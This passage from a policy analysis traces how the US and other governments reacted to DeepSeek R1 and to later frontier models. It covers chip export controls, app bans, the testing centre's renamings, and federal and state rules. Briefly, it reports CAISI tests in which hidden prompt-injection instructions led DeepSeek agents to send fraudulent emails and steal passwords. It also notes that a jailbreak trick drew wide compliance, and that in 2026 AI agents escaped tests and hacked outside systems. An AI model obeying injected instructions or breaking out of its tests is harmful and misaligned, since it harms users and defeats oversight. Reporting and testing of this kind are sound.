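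David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his complaint that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Trump had revoked the order a week before the market shock, so R1 can't have been his reason. R1 doesn't justify the decision in hindsight either. The order mostly required reports, and while it was in force OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model than R1. China also regulated its chatbots more strictly than America did, requiring companies to get official approval before offering one to the public.

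Sacks's estimate of China's progress was much more accurate. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he said that R1 was about as capable as o1 and that America was three to six months ahead. Epoch AI later put the average gap at seven months.

Senators disagreed about what R1 meant. In Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), the Democrat Mark Warner wondered whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek said, and wanted to keep the best American models away from China. The Republican John Cornyn relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought an open model was "good news" if it was genuine, because American companies could build on it. Ted Cruz, another Republican, blamed Biden's AI policies. R1 was ambiguous in the way Birkland describes, so a senator could cite it to support looser rules at home, tighter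 rules on exports, or both.

### Bills in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced the most drastic bill on 29 January, two days after the market shock. It would have banned the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China, joint AI research with Chinese organisations, and investment in some Chinese AI companies.

R1 was a poor argument for a bill banning AI imports from China and exports to it. DeepSeek had published its model and many of its methods, so in this case knowledge was flowing from China to America. The import ban would have made it harder for American developers to use work that was otherwise free. The export ban was more relevant to the problem R1 raised, but export controls already covered chips, the most important item.

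In the House, the Republican Darin LaHood and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed banning DeepSeek from federal employees' work devices. *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers A Wide U.S. Policy Response* (2025), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, compares the proposal to earlier restrictions on TikTok. It also lists a third bill, from the Republican Mark Green, that would have required the president to control exports of important technology to China. Green had been introducing versions of that bill since 2019, years before R1.

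None of the three bills became law in 2025. But in December, Congress included a narrower ban in the annual defence act, requiring the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek and its parent company.

### Restrictions on the app

Governments restricted DeepSeek's app much faster than Congress could pass a law. They did so because DeepSeek, according to its own privacy policy, sent users' data to China. Feroot, a Canadian security company, also found hidden code in the login process that connected to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company.

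| Government | What it restricted in early 2025 | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 30 January | DeepSeek's use of Italians' personal data | The GDPR: DeepSeek had not properly explained what it collected or where it kept it |
| Taiwan, 31 January | Use by government agencies | Information security: data might leak to China |
| Australia, 4 February | Use on federal government systems and devices | An unacceptable security risk, under the rules that protect government information |
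| South Korea, 15 February | New downloads from app stores | The law on personal data |
| US agencies, including NASA, the Pentagon and the Navy | Use on official devices | Data security |
| US states, including Texas, New York and Virginia | Use on state government devices or systems | Data security |

DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. It was more cooperative in South Korea, where it admitted that it had paid too little attention to local law. The app returned to South Korean app stores in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

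R1's sudden popularity caused these restrictions, since regulators have no reason to investigate an app nobody uses. The restrictions were mostly proportionate because governments knew where the data went, they used powers they already had, and civil servants could use other chatbots instead. South Korea's suspension was the best of them because the regulator told DeepSeek what to fix and lifted the suspension once DeepSeek had fixed it.

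The restrictions did not address every way of using R1. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek, so the privacy argument does not apply to them. As of February 2025, no government had published a careful assessment of whether the model itself was safe to use.

### Reversals in chip policy

American decisions about chips were more important than the app bans and much less consistent:

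- 15 January 2025: the Biden administration issues a worldwide system of chip licences, the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 9 April 2025: the Trump administration tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 in China.
- 13 May 2025: the administration announces that it will withdraw the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: the administration tells Nvidia that it will grant licences for the H20.
- August 2025: Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
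- December 2025: Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.
- November 2026: the administration restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China.

R1 probably influenced the April decision. It is hard to see that it influenced most of the others.

### The licence requirement for the H20

On 30 January 2025, the Republican chairman of the House's committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz. They asked him to review the case for controlling the chips that DeepSeek depended on. According to Wiley Rein, these included the H20, which Nvidia had designed to be just weak enough to sell in China. According to the committee's *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they argued that DeepSeek's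 use of the H800, an earlier chip of the same kind, showed that officials had to update the controls more often. This was sensible, since the government had taken about a year to close the loophole that allowed H800 sales.

But officials may not have needed the letter. Trump had ordered a review of export controls on 20 January, before R1 became famous. According to the consultancy FGS Global, Bloomberg had already reported that the administration was considering restrictions on the H20.

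The licence requirement came eleven weeks after R1's release. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had cited the risk that H20s would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips, which made it harder for Nvidia to sell a slightly altered version as it had done before.

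R1 had made Nvidia's H20 chip more important, because the chip is well suited to running reasoning models. Nellis reported for Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought that Tencent had very likely already exceeded the existing limits on supercomputers, and that DeepSeek had probably done so when it trained V3.

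R1 gave officials an argument and some new evidence for the H20 measure, which they were already considering. It may have brought the decision forward, but the trade war may have done so instead, because Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in the same week as the decision. If records show that officials had set a date for the decision before 27 January, then R1 did not bring it forward.

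If export controls are worth having, the licence requirement was well targeted, because DeepSeek had struggled to serve its new users and the H20 was the best chip it could legally buy for that purpose. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the requirement began, but the requirement also led it to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

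### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule five days before DeepSeek released R1. According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the rule would have required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide and imposed the first export controls on the weights of AI models. It sorted countries into tiers, with the closest allies facing the fewest restrictions. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries, a common smuggling method.

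The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended the dozens of countries in the second tier. Chip companies and allied governments had made similar complaints. BIS did not list DeepSeek among its reasons.

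R1 had, if anything, strengthened the case for watching third countries. The administration recognised the problem, since on the same day it published guidance on diversion and warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. But guidance is much weaker than a licence requirement. BIS also promised a replacement rule, but companies waited 18 months for anything like one. Even the formal repeal of the old rule took until November 2026. Rejecting a worldwide system was defensible, but leaving the known gap open for so long was not a response to any evidence.

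### From the H20 to the H200

The US government reversed its position on the H20 in July 2025, after a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to an agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. In the three months since April, nobody had shown that the H20 was less useful to Chinese AI developers than officials had thought.

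Huang and Sacks had a serious argument for selling the chip. They believed that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the extra money to improve its chips, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. R1 could also be used to support this argument. The Internet Governance Project thought in early 2025 that the controls were making Chinese companies more competitive.

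The August deal is harder to defend as security policy. Nvidia's 15 percent payment to the Treasury did not reduce any danger that H20s posed in Chinese hands, and if they posed none, there was no security reason to require a licence.

In December, eight months after restricting the H20, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. Both are more plausible explanations than anything known about DeepSeek, though the order of events doesn't prove that either caused the decision. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing applications individually. The arrangement imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the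 United States on their way to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved total is over 400 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals came between December 2025 and May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of businesses it says have links to the Chinese military.

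BIS staff apparently had doubts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

Few of the chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, but most of the chips they were allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China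 under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

China's government was waiting for Chinese-made chips rather than accepting American ones. This partly confirms Huang's argument, since Beijing evidently took the danger of dependence seriously. It also shows the argument's weakness, because making China dependent on American chips works only if China buys them. For much of 2026, Chinese import policy did more than American export policy to keep H200s out of mainland China.

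### The crackdown of November 2026

The replacement for the diffusion rule came on 15 November 2026, almost two years after R1. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though many American buyers are exempt. They also need one for a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

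"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H800 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the limit, so the rule is strict enough to affect a developer that wants to train a model like V3 in a rented data centre abroad.

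The immediate cause of the rule was probably a scandal. Huang had resigned that month over allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) says this increased scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and saw it as a sign of the scandal's influence on policy. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which agencies rarely say about their own regulations.

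This is close to Kingdon's account of how policy gets made. Specialists pointed out the remote-access loophole in January 2025, when R1 gave Washington strong reason to listen, but the government closed it in November 2026 because of an event unrelated to AI's capabilities. The measure fits the evidence from R1 better than almost anything the government did between those dates.

Two days after the announcement, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. At the end of 2026, the H200 policy was still in place, but Nvidia had stopped using it.

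### The government's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI, the government's testing centre, produced the most careful American response to R1. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it published its first results on DeepSeek on 30 September.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, with the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. A comparable American model was 35 percent cheaper to use on average, which contradicted the popular belief that DeepSeek's great advantage was its price.

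The security findings were more useful for deciding whether to use these models. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

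The first result, on hijacking, matters more. Anyone who wants a downloadable model to answer malicious requests can remove its safeguards anyway, but an honest business could install one without knowing how easily outsiders can hijack it. The app bans of early 2025 did not address this danger, which exists even if the business runs the model on its own computers and sends nothing to China.

Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", and a government has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its testing. In 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, the opposite of what CAISI had found about price the year before.

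The evaluation took eight months, so it came too late to inform the first bans and bills. It did officially answer Warner's question from January about whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it said. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since R1's release.

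## What became of the American federal measures

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order of October 2023, on his first day back in office, which ended companies' duty to report on powerful models. The government's testing institute continued under a new name, and nobody withdrew the companies' voluntary commitments. In 2026, after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do, Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their best models before release, which Biden's order had not asked for.

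### What ended in January 2025

Biden's order had been in force for almost fifteen months, and agencies had finished many of its tasks. NIST had published a guide to the risks of generative AI, and companies could keep using it because it had always been voluntary. The OMB had issued guidance on how agencies should use AI. The 2020 law still required the office to provide such guidance, so Trump's OMB replaced it in April 2025 rather than dropping it.

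The reporting requirement was much further from complete. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent selected AI companies a one-off survey, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* adds that the survey was mandatory and major developers and cloud providers had answered it by September. That month the department proposed a permanent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), companies would have reported on their models and large computing clusters every quarter under the Defense Production Act. The bureau would have had to ask about safety tests and the protection of model weights, and could have asked about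 almost anything else.

The bureau had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order, and the rule never took effect, so the newest part of Biden's order produced only a first round of answers. The bureau might have finished before the election if it had worked faster, but that would probably have achieved little, because the Trump administration could have declined to enforce the rule, as it did with the diffusion rule on chips long before formally repealing it.

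### Whether companies kept their promises

Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, making sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

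OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple scored 13 and the average was 53. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. They did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, at 92 percent, but half of them made no models that generate images or audio.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports about their models, but not evidence for every other promise. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some of the sixteen hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and blame the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor them.

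The study can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The government clearly made a difference on one question, though. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, and they got it because they had signed agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.

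### One institute under three names

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST soon after Biden signed his order. The institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Its future looked doubtful after Trump took office, and the administration left it out of the Paris summit in February 2025.

In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June, the new name had dropped "safety" and was instead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people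 had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" (CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)). But a week earlier he had described it as a place where companies could find out whether a model was safe, while promising that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

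The change was smaller than Lutnick made it sound, since the old institute had never regulated anything either. The centre would still test models, write guidance and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It also became industry's main government contact for testing, and gained the tasks of comparing American models with foreign ones and opposing burdensome regulation abroad. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, MacKenzie saw the survival of the "core mission" as a sign of bipartisan support.

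In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). As a result, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly the same as in 2025 apart from the new term. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They do not include loss of control, which Biden's order had named, although AI agents had escaped from their tests that summer.

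Peters and Hogwood found in their study of federal organisations that governments often replace hastily founded bodies with similar ones, which is roughly what happened here. The centre's funding also fits Downs's remark that such bodies survive with too little money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

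### From Mythos to a new executive order

Anthropic showed Claude Mythos to a limited group of companies and security researchers in April 2026, and the White House soon began discussing a response with the industry. The testing centre was poorly prepared to help. Its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

Even so, the centre signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan. In the month after Mythos appeared, the government more than doubled the number of companies whose models it could test. It could do this quickly because it already had a testing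 body and two agreements to build on.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but changed his mind, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar text on 2 June. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that it had a shorter review period than an earlier draft, which industry representatives had said would slow product releases.

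Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for the models that are best at hacking:

1. The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are good enough at it to count as "covered frontier models".
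2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

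In the order's text, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, although several accounts describe them as coming before public release. The order's timing could give defenders some additional time, but the order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else does.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, until officials set a better definition | Hacking ability, measured by a classified test |
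| Scope | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but also civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI | Cybersecurity, including the government's own defences |
| Binding on companies? | Yes, they had to report, but they needed no approval to release a model | No, and the order says it authorises no licensing |
| Legal basis | The Defense Production Act, for the reporting duties | The president's general powers, with no specific law named |
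| Who tests | Developers, who had to report the results | The NSA and other agencies, if developers agree |

Crowell & Moring called the new order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far, and thought it broader than Biden's. Trump's order does go further on access, because the government now asks for the model itself, where under Biden's order it asked for test results. But Biden's order covered far more subjects and let the government compel companies to answer. The government had also already been getting early access to some models through the safety institute since 2024.

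The trigger clearly improves on a compute threshold because it measures a dangerous ability directly, but outsiders can't judge a classified test. Companies may also stay out of the scheme, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it.

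Within two weeks of the signing, the administration made Anthropic withdraw its model Fable. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes the free-market analyst Adam Thierer, who concluded that government vetting was "not voluntary at all" and suspected that the administration's real priority was "taking down Anthropic". According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), the administration and Anthropic had been fighting since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk".

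Fable's hacking skills may have been a good reason to intervene. But under Biden's order, which Thierer had also criticised, a company at least knew what the government required of it. In June 2026, a company with no formal obligations could still be forced on a Friday afternoon to withdraw a product worldwide.

### The industry accord of September 2026

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and six companies responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were those three plus Google, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

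- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking systems by accident.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

This is more specific about who is responsible for what than the 2023 commitments were, and the board committee addresses a real weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, another internal team would have helped little unless someone could make the executives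 listen to it.

But the accord repeats the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the first set of promises. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor companies' compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text says that laws may eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

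### The testing centre and the White House

That October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Mythos appeared. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

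In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story published by ABC News, that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also running the centre. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress had been asking why since August. The centre still published general guidance. NIST was inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and had issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

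Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has publicly shown that the White House altered a result, and the reports stopped before the new arrangement became known. But outsiders have reason to trust the centre over a company's own testers because it has no product to sell. They have much less reason to trust it if it keeps its results secret and answers to an office that wants American AI to win. By December the public was learning from the British institute how well OpenAI's newest models could hack.

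### Why Biden's order did not last

One explanation for the order's short life is that Biden issued it without Congress, so Trump could revoke it without Congress. The OMB's guidance supports this, since its legal basis survived the change of president. But this explains only why Trump could easily revoke the order, not why he chose to, since presidents often keep orders they could cancel. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump signed an order on identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Biden kept it and built on it in 2023. The testing institute also survived, although no law had established it.

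Partisanship better explains why Trump wanted the order revoked, though this would have been hard to predict in 2022. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators' offices, carried out in late 2021 and early 2022, with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found support in both parties, even for some kinds of binding regulation, because AI was not yet an established political issue or associated with either party.

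Advocates could therefore choose which established policy field to attach an issue to, which the study calls "subsystem shopping". For example, someone worried about a biased pricing algorithm might present it as a problem of insurance or of racial justice, and the insurance framing would probably meet much less Republican resistance. The study identifies four things that can make such an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate and which field the issue becomes attached to.

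Biden's order arguably set off several of these at once. It combined frontier-model testing with civil rights and worker protections, on which the parties already disagreed, and it used emergency powers to compel private companies. A narrower order might have looked less like a Democratic programme. The study's evidence isn't enough to confirm this, because it comes from the states and ends before ChatGPT's release. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted for the study replied, and its case studies cover only laws that passed, which makes cooperation look more common than it was.

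The way Trump revoked the order is better evidence of partisanship. His order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", cancelled dozens of Biden's measures at once, so he didn't need to object to AI testing in particular to sign it. His administration then kept the testing and removed the word "safety" from the testing institute's name. It did this almost a year before Mythos, so new evidence of danger can't be the reason the testing survived. Republican voters and officials had not demanded that AI rules in general be revoked, and most Republican local officials in the 2023 survey by Hatz and colleagues favoured such rules.

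Industry opposition explains the revocation less well than it explains what came later. Investors such as Marc Andreessen disliked Biden's approach, and their complaints may have encouraged Trump. But OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to let the institute test their models, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The industry's influence is clearer in the new order, where the review shrank from 90 days to 30 after companies objected.

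### Whether the revival vindicates the first order

Trump's return to the subject is good evidence that part of Biden's concern was justified. Trump had called Biden's order harmful and had no wish to prove him right, but he later asked for access to unreleased models because they might threaten computer security, a danger identified in that order.

It is much weaker evidence for the methods of 2023. Trump's order did not bring back the compute threshold or the compulsory reports, and nobody has shown that officials would have learned about Mythos any sooner from those reports. Anthropic already had an agreement with the testing centre. The institute proved to be the most useful part of the earlier policy in 2026. It had seemed the least ambitious part, and Anton Leicht had wanted governments to concentrate on it in the first place.

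The sequence also suggests that the federal government still waits for shocks before it acts. The testing agreements and the June order came within two months of Mythos, and the accord came within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face. Between January 2025 and April 2026, while models improved quickly, the administration added little to federal oversight of American frontier models. It also failed to prepare for the next shock, since the centre entered the spring of 2026 with a tiny budget and no settled leadership.

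Mythos alarmed officials because of an ability it had demonstrated, and the order that followed dealt mainly with that ability. The order was therefore better targeted than much of what governments did in 2023, but it came only after a company had built the model and told the government what it could do.

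## What became of the measures in US states, Europe, Britain and at the summits

By the end of 2026, California and the European Union had binding rules for developers of frontier models, but the US federal government had none. Britain had no such law, though its testing institute had grown. The international summits continued, with more countries attending and much less discussion of safety.

### California and New York

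Congress failed to pass an AI law, which left room for the states. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to over 131 by 2024, and that 31 states had set up committees to study AI. The 18 committees that had published reports wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, so fear of frontier models probably explains little of this activity.

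California's SB 1047 would have placed heavy requirements on developers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. DeepSeek's R1 soon gave his objection some support. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection can't fully explain the veto. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers.

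| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for yearly outside audits | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of mass casualties or similar harm is unreasonable | No ban on release | No ban on release in the final version |
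| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Fate | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three. The law therefore resulted more from a year of redrafting than from any new surprise. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it similar to SB 53.

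The events of 2026 exposed gaps in SB 53. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 and the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so agents that break into another company during a test may fall outside that part of the definition.

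### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI while offering no federal rules in return. Under their ten-year moratorium, part of the summer 2025 budget bill, states that regulated AI would have risked losing federal money. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail.

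By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not adopt it. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could succeed only through the courts or by pressuring state legislators.

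The proposals of 2026 offered more in exchange:

- In June, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group told the authors of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators had a stronger draft, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

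By the end of September the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026)). Democrats then won control of Congress from January 2027, though Trump can veto the bills they pass. They plan many bills on AI and data centres (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)), and argue that AI's rapid growth makes action necessary (Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)).

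At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because of the same disagreements that had kept it from regulating AI itself.

### Why Europe delayed only part of its law

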